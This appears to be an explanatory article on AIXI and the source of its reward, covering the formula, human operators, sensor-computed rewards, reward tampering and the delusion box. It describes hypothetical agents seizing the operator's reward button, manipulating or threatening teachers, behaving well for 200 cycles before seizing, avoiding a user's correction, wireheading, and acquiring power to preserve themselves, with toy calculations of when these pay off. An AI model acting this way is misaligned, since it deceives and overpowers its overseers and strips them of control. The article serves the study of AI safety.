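# Where an AIXI-style agent's reward would come from

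## The AIXI agent and its reward input

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that acts to collect as much reward as possible in a world it initially knows almost nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it from about 2000 onward. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from a numerical signal of success instead of from worked answers. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it requires a calculation that no program can finish, so researchers use it as a limiting case for thinking about real systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still presents AIXI as the best understood formal account of the upper limit of machine intelligence.

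AIXI's definition specifies what the agent does with its reward, but not who or what supplies it. With no change to this definition, the agent should, given time, learn to win at chess if a chess referee supplies the reward, or to stay near a charger if its own battery gauge does.

### The formula, term by term

Time runs in discrete cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward $r_k$. The sequence of all actions and percepts so far is the history. Nonzero rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess player that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle.

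An earlier and longer article, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pictures the cycle as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes) sharing a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape and reads its percepts from the other. The environment does the reverse, and each machine has a private work tape that the other cannot read. So far the arrangement is symmetric, and nothing marks either machine as the agent. The symmetry breaks when one machine's input splits into an ordinary part and a reward part, and that machine has the task of maximising the reward part. (Hutter's reason for making the arrangement one-way is that humans will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what counts as good.)

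Let $U$ be a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, and let $m$ be the last cycle of the agent's life. The simplest version of AIXI then fits on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over environment programs $q$, which take the agent's actions as input and print a sequence of percepts. A program counts only if it reproduces the whole history so far and then continues with the particular future percepts under consideration. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on prediction. They make simple environments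 more probable than complicated ones without ruling out any computable environment. The agent learns by elimination, since a program drops out for good once its output departs from the history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* likens this process to an ideal scientist investigating a black box, and in AIXI's case part of what is being investigated is the agent's own reward.

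The square bracket holds the total reward from now until cycle $m$, which the agent maximises. The number of future cycles that count is the horizon, which has to be long enough for the task. Hutter points out that an agent that looked only at its next reward would play chess very badly, even if the designer gave finer-grained rewards based on piece counts.

The formula alternates $\max$ and $\sum$ because the agent chooses its actions but not its percepts, so it maximises over actions and averages over percepts. It does this in chronological order, because the best action in cycle $k+1$ may depend on the percept received in cycle $k$. A chess engine searches in much the same way, except that it assumes the opponent will make the strongest reply, while AIXI averages over programs. The weights in the formula do not add up to one, but rescaling them into probabilities would multiply the value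 of every option by the same factor, so the choice of action would not change.

Reward enters through the condition under the last sum, which requires the program $q$ to print $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$, with rewards and observations in the same stream. AIXI therefore has no reward function of its own that takes a situation and returns its value. A chess engine can use its built-in scoring rule to evaluate a position it has never encountered, but AIXI can only run the programs still consistent with its history and read the rewards they print.

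Genewein and colleagues describe the same fact in the terms of current machine learning. An environment, in their account, combines dynamics (how the world changes and what the agent perceives of it) with a reward function, and AIXI starts out uncertain about both. It considers every computable version of each and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as percepts come in. Simpler reward functions start with exponentially more weight, so AIXI has expectations about what will be rewarded before it receives any reward. It explores only where it expects that learning more will bring higher reward later, and it stops once it is sure enough. In the one-line formula, a single program outputs both observations and rewards, so the division between dynamics and reward function is only a way of describing that program.

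### Two programs and one history

As an example of this uncertainty, suppose an agent has two actions, pressing a lever and waiting, and its only observation is whether a lamp is on or off. Suppose also that only two environment programs are consistent with the first three cycles. Program A gives a reward of 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting. Program B gives a reward of 1 for pressing if the lamp was on at the end of the previous cycle, or for waiting if it was off. It treats the lamp as on before the first cycle. Both programs output the same lamp signals.

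| Cycle | Action | Lamp at end of cycle | Reward under A | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | press | on | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | wait | on | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | press | off | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | press | off | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | wait | off | 0 | 1 |

The agent has tried both actions and seen both rewards, but its history still fits both programs. Their outputs differ in cycle 4 only because the lamp has gone out.

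If A is 10 bits long and B is 12, their weights are $1/1024$ and $1/4096$. The ratio is four to one, so A's probability is 0.8 and B's is 0.2. (The lengths, and therefore the ratio, depend on the choice of universal machine.) If cycle 4 is the last, the expected reward is 0.8 for pressing and 0.2 for waiting, so AIXI presses.

If the agent lives one cycle longer and the lamp stays off, the reward in cycle 4 eliminates one of the two programs whatever the agent does, so it can get a reward of 1 for certain in cycle 5. Pressing first gives an expected total reward of $0.8 + 1 = 1.8$, and waiting first gives $0.2 + 1 = 1.2$. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could expect at most $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$, by pressing twice. The extra 0.2 comes from alternating maximising and averaging, which lets the choice in cycle 5 depend on the reward in cycle 4.

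The real AIXI would have infinitely many surviving programs at this point, including programs that reward pressing until cycle 1,000 and then stop. Longer histories rule out more of them. But a trainer who wanted the agent to press the lever would have given the same three numbers as a trainer who wanted it to obey the lamp, so AIXI can't tell them apart from the numbers, which are its only evidence.

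### Three meanings of "source"

Three things in the example could be called the source of the reward. Inside the formalism, the source is the environment program that outputs the number. In the world, it is a physical thing at the other end of a wire, such as a teacher with a keypad, a gauge, or a scoring program on another computer. People also speak of the reward as coming from a goal, the purpose that the designer had in mind. Catt (2022) uses this third sense in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised at the Australian National University, where the designer encodes the goal in the rewards, for instance by giving positive rewards for wins at chess and negative ones for losses.

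These meanings are easy to confuse until something breaks. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward combines its own "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body parts, with reward and punishment from teachers. The designer's purpose is presumably a robot that stays in working order and does as its teachers ask. The physical source is a set of sensors, some teachers, and whatever circuit adds their numbers together. If the battery sensor sticks at "full", the purpose stays the same but the physical source is faulty. The program that best accounts for the robot's history is now one that prints the stuck reading, because programs in which the number still follows the charge no longer fit that history.

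Only the program appears in the formula. The physical thing affects AIXI through the numbers it produces, and the purpose affects AIXI only to the extent that the physical thing carries it out. The phrase "source of reward" is best used for the physical thing, which a builder can choose and the agent's actions may be able to affect.

### What the optimality results cover

AIXI's reputation rests on theorems about its performance. The central one, as Genewein and colleagues state it, is that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward of any agent, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior. AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment. Hutter also shows that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Catt considers Pareto optimality too weak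 to be useful.

The weaker, averaged claim is safer than the claim that AIXI eventually does as well in every environment as an agent that knows the environment. In an example that Hutter calls HeavenHell, the agent's first action sends it either to a state where every later reward is 1 or to a state where every later reward is 0. In one environment action 1 leads to heaven, and in the other action 0 does. An agent that knew which environment it was in would collect the maximum reward, but whichever action an uninformed agent picks, there is an environment in which it gets no reward for the rest of its life. Catt writes that AIXI eventually acts as well as the best agent for any environment in its class, but a few paragraphs later reports a 2010 proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI cannot converge to the informed optimal agent in all computable environments.

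These results, strong or weak, all treat environments as programs, and in a program the reward is a symbol on the output tape. For example, one environment might give a reward between 0 and 1 for sorting medical records correctly. A second program could run the first and print $1 - r$ wherever the first would print $r$. This program is only slightly longer and rewards mistakes, and the theorems apply to it equally. An AIXI agent that ruined the records in the second environment would be collecting its reward as competently as one that sorted them in the first.

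The optimality results measure performance by the reward itself, so they hold whatever the source of reward is and cannot settle whether the reward does anyone any good. Better knowledge of the world would not help, because an agent that knew its environment exactly would still maximise the same number. Genewein and colleagues discuss a related objection, that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for building systems that are useful in this one. Narrowing the class of worlds might answer that objection, but it would require stronger assumptions and still not settle whether the reward does any good. Hutter does not claim that the optimality results settle this. His list of questions about an AIXI robot let loose in society includes whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly or would be egoists, psychopaths or killers, and he describes many of the questions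 on the list as essentially unexplored.

### The reward space as a free choice

The theory openly leaves the builder to choose the reward space, which is the set of values a reward may take, such as every number between 0 and 1 or only 0 and 1. Catt calls it a "free variable" and an unspecified implementation detail. The usual range is 0 to 1, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding the same amount to each does not change which actions are best. This assumes that the rewards do not stop, because their sign affects how the agent values its own death.

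Catt examines how much the choice of reward space matters by taking the extreme case of a single bit. Where the original environment gives a reward of 0.7, the binary version gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward in that cycle is the same. Catt proves that a Bayesian agent restricted to binary rewards keeps the mathematical property on which convergence to the true environment depends, and concludes that the choice of reward space does not affect performance in the limit.

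However, the same chapter proves that a binary version cannot always reproduce the exact value of every situation. The counterexample uses three possible first rewards. After a first reward of 0, every later reward is 1. After a first reward of ½, later rewards are 1 with probability ⅔ and otherwise 0. After a first reward of 1, they are 1 with probability ⅓ and otherwise 0. Any rule that encodes the three first rewards in two symbols must give at least two of them the same symbol, so the agent cannot tell the futures that follow them apart. The counterexample works because a reward is part of the percept and carries information about the world as well as a score. The approximate value may still be recoverable, and exact equivalence does hold for a large class of environments in which what happens next does not depend on past rewards, provided that the agent's own choices ignore them too.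 That class includes the Markov decision processes of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which only the current state matters.

Catt's free variable concerns which reward numbers may arrive, but none of the formula's settings determines which one does. Hutter calls the theory complete because AIXI's actions follow uniquely once the sets of actions and percepts, the universal machine and the lifetime are fixed. This is true of the agent's side of the exchange.

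Anyone who built an AIXI-style agent would have to decide where its reward comes from. A human operator could watch the agent and enter a number each cycle, or a sensor or program could compute the number automatically. The reward could also come from built-in drives, such as keeping the battery charged or gaining knowledge about the environment. A designer could instead remove the reward input and give the agent a utility function that scores histories or states of the world. Or the agent could treat what people do, including any rewards they give, as evidence about what they want, and act on its best estimate.

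## Reward given by a human operator

Hutter expects that people will one day be the agent's environment and supply its reward. Reward runs only from them to the agent, but Hutter notes that they can also learn from the agent and could even read part of its output as a score for themselves. Unlike the agent, they wouldn't have to learn from their score. The arrangement doesn't prevent the agent from becoming more intelligent than its teachers.

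Hutter holds that most, if not all, aspects of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function, and that an AI system should aim to be useful to people. Except in special cases, though, nobody can write down the utility function for that goal in advance. A human operator can instead provide a long series of judgements, because a person who could never define a good translation can still recognise one.

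### Teaching by reward

Hutter says little about training because he regards it as a general matter, not specific to AIXI. The teacher should move from simple tasks to complex ones, present enough knowledge through the observations, and score the agent's outputs reasonably, which he admits is a truism. Background knowledge can come in any format during the first few cycles, and AIXI will soon work out how to read it as long as the rule for interpreting it is short.

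His most concrete advice is to start with simple tasks and give positive reward to roughly the better half of the outputs, which maximises the information in the reward. With only two possible rewards, each one carries one bit of information when both are equally likely. A teacher who approves nine outputs in ten conveys less than half a bit per reward on average, because the agent could usually have guessed the reward.

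An agent taught in this way also learns about its teacher. *The Problem with AIXI*, a critical dialogue, gives the example of a trainer who punishes an AIXI agent more and more as it nears the edge of a cliff. The agent correctly suspects that the punishments will stop once nobody is there to give them. When it gets a chance to test this, it walks to the edge unsupervised and loses no reward. The agent's learning has worked, since it now predicts its rewards better, but the trainer wanted it to learn about the cliff.

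A more capable agent could do more with knowledge of this kind. Hutter concedes that sufficiently intelligent agents may raise their rewards by psychologically manipulating their human teachers, or by threatening them. He calls this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause and says it has nothing specifically to do with AIXI, since any intelligence superior to ours is capable of manipulating us. (He is more hopeful about an agent rewarded for its own survival, which he thinks would probably resist hacking its reward.)

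Hutter's defence is half right, because superior intelligence in general brings the ability to manipulate people but not a motive. An agent that maximises a number has a motive to manipulate people as soon as they control the number, while a very intelligent system with nothing to gain from what its teachers type has no such motive. What Hutter describes is usually called tampering, which means acting on the source of reward, or on the channel that carries it, so that the number rises without the agent doing the task any better.

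### What seizing the button is worth

The strength of the agent's motive to seize the operator's reward button depends on a few quantities, whose interaction a toy calculation can show. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, that the agent adds up its rewards over the next 1,000 cycles, and that the operator gives it 0.8 per cycle for good work. Trying to seize the button instead would take 50 cycles, during which the agent would receive nothing. If it succeeds, it gives itself a reward of 1 in each of the remaining 950 cycles. If it fails, the operator never rewards it again.

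Obedience is worth 800. If $p$ is the chance of success, seizing is worth $950p$, so it has the higher expected value when $p$ exceeds $800/950$, or about 0.84. AIXI assigns a weight to every environment program that fits its history, and $p$ is the share of that weight held by programs in which the plan works. Whether anyone would approve of the plan matters only if it affects the rewards.

More generally, if the operator pays $w$ per cycle, the horizon is $N$ cycles and the attempt takes $t$ of them, seizing wins when

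$$p > \frac{wN}{N-t}.$$

If the operator's payments also have a probability $\delta$ of stopping for good in each cycle, and seizing the button would remove that risk, the value of obedience in the numerator falls from $wN$ to $w\,[1-(1-\delta)^N]/\delta$. The table keeps the attempt at 50 cycles and varies the other parameters.

| Pay per cycle | Horizon (cycles) | Risk per cycle that pay stops | Value of obedience | Seizing wins if $p$ exceeds |
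|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | none | 160 | never |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | none | 800 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | none | 8,000 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | none | 500 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1,000 | none | 1,000 | never |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 632 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.10 |

Generous reward for honest work greatly reduces the agent's incentive to cheat. If its best honest work earns the maximum reward of 1 per cycle, the agent has nothing to gain by cheating, since even an attempt certain to succeed would bring a total of 950, against 1,000 for honest work. An operator who entered 1 in every cycle regardless of what the agent did would also remove the incentive, but the agent would then learn nothing from its rewards.

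Following Hutter's advice on training would have the opposite effect. A teacher who approves only the better half of the outputs gives an average reward of about 0.5 per cycle, which lowers the threshold to 0.53. The average would rise as the agent mastered a fixed task, but it would stay at about 0.5 if the teacher kept raising the standard to keep the rewards informative.

A short horizon also protects the operator. If the operator gives a reward of 0.8 per cycle, an agent with a horizon of fewer than 250 cycles will not give up 50 cycles of reward for an attempt, even if success is certain. As the horizon grows, those 50 cycles matter less, and the probability of success the agent requires falls towards 0.8, the operator's reward as a fraction of the maximum.

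The last two rows are worrying. A one-in-a-thousand risk per cycle that the rewards end cuts the value of perfectly rewarded obedience from 1,000 to about 632. Over 10,000 cycles the effect is much larger, because the agent can expect at most about 1,000 more rewards however far ahead it looks, while a successful seizure would bring 9,950. A chance of success of roughly one in ten is then enough to make seizure worth attempting, so a generous operator is safe only if the agent is confident that the generosity will last.

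This result depends on the risk coming from the operator. If the reward might stop because the agent's hardware could wear out, seizing the button would not help. Even if the seizure were certain to succeed, it would be worth only about 583, against 632 for obedience, so the agent would keep working. An operator with no ill will can still put the agent's reward at risk by falling ill, running out of money or ending the experiment.

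An operator who gave up the power to stop paying would also give up the deterrent. In the first case, if the operator forgave the agent after a failed attempt and resumed paying 0.8, seizing would be worth $760 + 190p$. That beats 800 once $p$ exceeds 0.21, where before it had to exceed 0.84. The risk of losing its pay for misconduct therefore discourages the agent from seizing, but if it might lose its pay for any other reason, it has an incentive to act first. In practice it is hard to see how an operator could have the power to stop paying for misconduct without also being able to stop for other reasons.

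For AIXI, a permanent end to rewards has much in common with death. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than one, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the shortfall can naturally be read as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. The missing probability adds nothing to the expected total reward, so death counts the same as a reward of 0 in every remaining cycle. If an operator gives only rewards between −1 and 0, a permanent end to rewards is therefore the best possible outcome, and the agent gains by getting the operator to stop.

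### Manipulation and patience

Seizing the button can lose the agent a lot of reward. Suppose the agent instead tries to flatter or mislead its operator, which takes only 5 cycles away from its work, and a failed attempt goes unnoticed. Success raises the reward to 1 per cycle for the remaining 995 cycles, and failure leaves it at 0.8. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than about a 2% chance of success. On these numbers, psychological manipulation, Hutter's first worry, is far more tempting than an open threat or a seizure.

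Manipulation may also go further than flattery. Bill Hibbard had proposed AI systems that would value people's long-term life satisfaction and learn to recognise it. He withdrew the idea in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* because such a system would maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He called this a specific example of the general problem that Hutter described in his 2005 book. An agent rewarded for the operator's contentment instead of for a press of the button can still reach the source of its reward, because the operator is also part of the environment.

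The agent can also wait before seizing the button. Suppose its chance of success is only 0.7 today, but 200 cycles of good work would teach it enough about the operator to raise the chance to 0.95. Seizing now is worth 665 and obeying throughout is worth 800. Working for 200 cycles and then seizing is worth $160 + 712.5 = 872.5$, the most of the three. AIXI plans all the way to its horizon, so it considers such delays automatically. During those 200 cycles the agent behaves exactly like one that would never touch the button, so the operator can't use a record of good behaviour to rule out a later seizure.

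These figures come from made-up inputs, so they don't indicate how a real machine would estimate its chances. An agent that knew little about its surroundings might put $p$ close to zero for a long time. But the figures do show that nothing in AIXI's definition guarantees obedience, since the agent obeys only as long as it expects more reward from obeying.

### The dispute from 2002 to 2024

In April 2002 Hutter announced his theory on the everything-list, a mailing list. The computer scientist Wei Dai (2002) replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers*. He presumed that a real agent wants to achieve something other than a high number, and pointed out that in Hutter's model these real objectives are part of the environment, which has to judge the agent's decisions. He argued that unless the part that judges is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit the judge's weaknesses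 and collect rewards without achieving any real objective, much as drug abusers do. If we simply assume a clever enough judge, he wrote, "we've just moved the problem around".

Dai's argument bears on Hutter's truism about scoring outputs in a reasonable way, because it concerns whether anyone could do so for an agent cleverer than themselves. Dai's condition is probably too strong for some tasks. Hutter's article discusses decrypting a message whose key depends on the two prime factors of a very large number. Finding the factors takes an extremely long time, but multiplying them to check the answer is quick, so a teacher with a computer could correctly reward a result she could never have found. Few of the things people want from a superior intelligence are this easy to check. Scoring a plan for a national economy, for example, requires judging its consequences, and a less intelligent judge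 can be fooled about those. Even an easy check protects only the teacher's judgement, and the agent may still be able to reach the reward button.

Dai suggested moving the evaluation out of the environment and into the agent. The agent's objectives would then have to concern the internal state of the environment and not just the information the agent receives, because people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. He expected this to be very difficult.

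In 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, claimed that discussions with people there had led Hutter to realise that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. In an email that an acquaintance made public with his permission, Hutter denied ever saying this and called these matters mainly open questions. Yudkowsky allowed that he might have misremembered, but he still recalled Hutter answering the concern by proposing a variant of AIXI so short-sighted that it would stay in its box and press its button.

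Hutter's published concession covers manipulation and threats. Yudkowsky goes further, claiming that AIXI would seize the reward button and then kill people. AIXI's definition implies that it would seize the button whenever the chance of success is above the threshold. The claim that it would then kill people also assumes that living people remain a danger to the rewards it has secured.

The toy example shows roughly how much this premise can matter. Suppose the agent has the button and 950 cycles left, but people still have a one in ten thousand chance each cycle of taking it back for good. The agent's expected reward is about 906 instead of 950, so a plan to remove the danger is worthwhile only if it gives up less than about 44 cycles of reward. With 9,950 cycles left, the same danger lowers expected reward by about 3,650, so a plan that gives up far more reward could be worthwhile. On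 these assumptions Yudkowsky's conclusion is plausible for a capable agent with a long horizon, though the agent might also find easier ways to make people harmless. The formula alone does not imply his conclusion, and AIXI's definition treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on, which no physical machine is.

Hutter's later work is much closer to Dai's view of the incentive. In *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, Everitt and Hutter write that reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents, because such agents have an incentive to bypass the task and set the reward sensor to its maximum. This is wireheading, the form of tampering in which the agent directly controls its own reward number. In 2003 Hutter had presented manipulating teachers as something any superior intelligence might do, but here he and Everitt treat the way the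 agent receives its reward as part of the problem.

The danger had become a main subject by 2024. Hutter's online publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, includes a 2024 textbook he wrote with David Quarel and Elliot Catt. It ends by discussing whether superintelligent agents can and will be built and what the consequences might be. The list also includes a talk, "ASI Safety via AIXI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In its abstract, Hutter writes that very intelligent agents would be expected to act to further their goals, which is potentially hazardous unless those goals are aligned with human ones. He considers AIXI and its variants ideal for studying such questions rigorously.

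In a talk transcribed on the forum page *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, Hutter compares wireheading to people taking drugs. The remedies he lists include setting up reinforcement learning so that agents have no incentive to tamper with their own goals, and giving them goals so short-sighted that they are less likely to seek power. He suggests that the agent leave risky decisions to a human mentor to address the separate danger of reckless exploration.

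According to a listener's notes on the same page, Hutter also conjectured that an unconstrained agent which had wireheaded would still act to preserve itself, and would acquire power over resources to do so. He offered this as a challenge for ambitious doctoral students. The listener leaned the other way, thinking that such an agent might alter itself until its bliss needed almost no resources, which would amount to suicide. For AIXI itself, Hutter's conjecture looks more likely. AIXI has no reward function of its own to rewrite, and it counts every cycle up to its horizon, so it would lose rewards by ending early. Hutter still presented the idea only as a conjecture, which is consistent with his 2012 statement that these were mainly open questions.

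### Somebody else's problem

A more basic complaint is that "a human operator" does not really answer the question of where reward comes from. In an online debate about whether intelligence is simple, a defender of AIXI argued that the agent needs no rule for turning states of the world into numbers, because it receives the reward as a number along with its observations and learns how the world produces it. His opponent asked what supplies that number. The defender said a human operator does, and the opponent replied that calling the really hard parts somebody else's problem does not solve them.

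The objection is a good one against anyone who claims AIXI shows that it is simple to build a machine that does what we want. The formula fits on one line only because the person at the keypad supplies everything people care about, and nobody knows how to write that down, even in a much longer formula. Dai had earlier made much the same point when he wrote that the problem had merely moved.

The usual reply is that AIXI was meant to define intelligence, and a definition of intelligence should leave goals out. Hutter says that the AI problem had not been well defined and offers AIXI as a possible definition. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of mailing-list messages on his website, includes a similar argument that intelligence is the maximisation of some quantity by a system that interacts with a changing environment, and that it doesn't always matter exactly which quantity.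 This argument seems right, though limited, because a definition that required good intentions could not describe an intelligent enemy.

Leaving goals out also has a practical benefit. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay by a specialist in the theory, argues that because AIXI pursues an explicit reward signal and nothing else, it is very hard to fool oneself into thinking it is friendly. A reader objects in the comments that the framework assumes a designer can give the agent any utility function, which limits its use for giving an agent the right goals. The essay's author agrees that there seems to be a major obstacle here, at least to thinking clearly about the problem, and accepts that using AIXI as a framework leads him to focus more on controlling an agent than on giving it good values.

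However, Hutter presents AIXI as more than a definition. In the introduction to his article, he says that we usually don't know the utility function or the environment in advance, and that the theory is supposed to solve both problems. The universal prior does address the unknown environment, although it is uncomputable. But AIXI can learn about the utility function only from the operator's rewards. It will serve the wishes behind those rewards as long as the operator can judge its work and it cannot get more reward by manipulating the operator.

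## Reward computed by a sensor or program

Instead of entering rewards by hand, a builder can have a machine compute them. The agent cannot flatter or threaten a machine, and a machine does not get tired. But the agent's actions may be able to affect the machine's physical parts, and the machine will detect only the kinds of tricks its programmer foresaw.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls the system that produces an agent's reward the reward process. It typically contains a sensor that gathers data, a program (the implemented reward function) that turns the data into a number, and sometimes a way for the user to update that program. The paper distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the user has in mind. AIXI maximises the observed reward.

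### From the event to the input

A cleaning robot might receive as its reward the fraction of the floor that is clean. When its brush removes a muddy footprint, a camera photographs the floor, a program calculates the fraction of tiles in the picture that are clean, a memory cell stores the result, and a wire carries it to the agent's input. New dirt arrives all the time, so a robot that cleans without tampering gets about 0.8 per cycle. The agent could raise the number at any of the five links, from the floor to the wire.

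| Link | What the agent could do | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Lock the doors so that nobody brings in dirt | The floor really is cleaner, but nobody can use the room |
| Sensor reading | Tape a picture of a clean floor over the lens | If the agent uses the same camera, it can no longer see the floor |
| Scoring program | Rewrite the program to return 1 for any picture | One change lasts until somebody repairs the program |
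| Stored number | Overwrite the memory cell | The next calculation replaces the number, so the agent has to keep doing it |
| Agent's input | Send its own signal down the wire | The camera, program and memory cell all still work if somebody checks them |

The agent can gain at most 0.2 per cycle at any link, as long as the scale stops at 1. The links differ in how long an attempt takes and how likely it is to work. AIXI would choose the link with the best combination of the two, so protecting four links helps little if the fifth is easy to reach.

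A program that divides the number of clean tiles by the total number of tiles cannot return more than 1, whatever picture it receives. An agent can bypass this limit by writing directly to the memory cell or wire that carries the reward. Unless the agent's input cuts off values outside the permitted range, the largest reward it can enter this way depends only on how the hardware represents numbers.

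An agent that locks the doors is exploiting a badly chosen reward function, which is usually called gaming. Everitt and colleagues don't count this as tampering, because the camera and the program still report the state of the floor correctly. They divide tampering into two kinds. In input tampering, the agent changes the relationship between the facts that matter for the task and the data the reward function receives. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, as when a robot turns its head, so only changes beyond the intended range count. In reward-function tampering, the agent interferes with the program, its output, or the process by which the user corrects the program.

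Their examples of input tampering include a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination and stops driving. For reward-function tampering, they cite a real bug in some versions of Super Mario. Certain sequences of moves make the game run arbitrary code, which a capable player could use to set the score directly. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that keeps its reward at the maximum. People usually maintain an automatic reward system, and the agent could tamper with the reward through the same channel they use for repairs.

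### Diamonds and rocks

Everitt and colleagues show both kinds of tampering in a small grid world, where the agent pushes diamonds and rocks around by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. In the version with a modifiable reward function, the observed reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

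Each $\theta$ is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. When the agent stands on a tile, that tile's value flips. The programmer made a mistake, so the agent starts with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both values.

Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. Here is the best the agent can do in each case.

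| What the agent does | Value of a diamond | Value of a rock | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then delivers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Flips the diamond value and delivers everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

A standard reinforcement-learning agent with enough time to collect the reward will therefore stay away from the user, step on the diamond tile once and deliver everything. The correction would reduce its reward, even though the user wants it made. An agent that scored its plans with its current reward function, rather than its later one, would gain nothing by stepping on the tile. Everitt and colleagues note an exception for a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state, as an operator who always enters 1 would.

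Stepping onto the diamond tile counts as tampering only because the designer has said that the tile stands for the reward function and that the agent is not supposed to touch it. The mathematics of the grid does not distinguish any of these moves from ordinary ones. AIXI's environment programs do not label tampering either, so an agent that learns exactly how its reward arises still has no reason to treat some causes of that reward as off limits.

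In the input-tampering grid, the reward function is fixed, but it counts only the diamonds in the agent's view, which covers the four tiles above and to its right. One special tile adds a fake diamond to this view, and the fake stays in view as the agent moves. The agent receives the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. Adding a fifth clears them all, so the agent has to stop at four.

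An agent that fakes its own observations so that it sees only diamonds cannot see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent avoids this problem if the reward function has its own camera, because it can then fake that camera's input and keep its own view clear. AIXI receives its reward as a number separate from its observations, so an AIXI-style robot could corrupt the data used to compute that number without losing any of the information it uses to plan.

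### The delusion box

In 2011 two researchers modelled all such shortcuts with a single device. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divide the environment into an inner environment, where everything of interest happens, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

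$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t),$$

where $d$ is a program that the agent itself writes as part of its action. At the start $d$ passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it at any time, and the inner environment has no access to it. Ring and Orseau then ask which agents would use the box. They compare four, all built like AIXI but with different utility functions.

| Agent | Utility | Which future cycles count | Uses the box? |
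|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest percept, between 0 and 1 | The next $m$ cycles, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 in the cycle when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All, with half the weight for each further cycle | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its next input correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ cycles, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Higher, the less probable its history was at the start | Only the cycle $m$ steps ahead | Not consistently |

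The reward-seeking agent has the simplest case. It programs the box to replace its reward with 1 and leaves the rest of its percept alone. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it does not use it. Trying the box is worth more than $P$ per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, since the agent can get at most 1 even in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

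$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With an honest reward of 0.8 this threshold is about 0.83, and with 0.5 it is about 0.67. Both figures are conservative, because the argument assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing and that working earns the maximum reward in any world without a box. An agent that could try the box for one cycle and then return to work would need far less confidence.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward input, but its goal is a condition on its observations, so it can satisfy the goal by using the delusion box to produce the right observations. Each further cycle halves the value of success, so the agent also favors faster routes to the goal. If three observations would satisfy the goal and bringing them about without the box would take ten actions, then by Ring and Orseau's bound the agent uses the box once its probability exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%. Removing the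 reward input therefore does not solve the problem if the agent still judges success by its observations.

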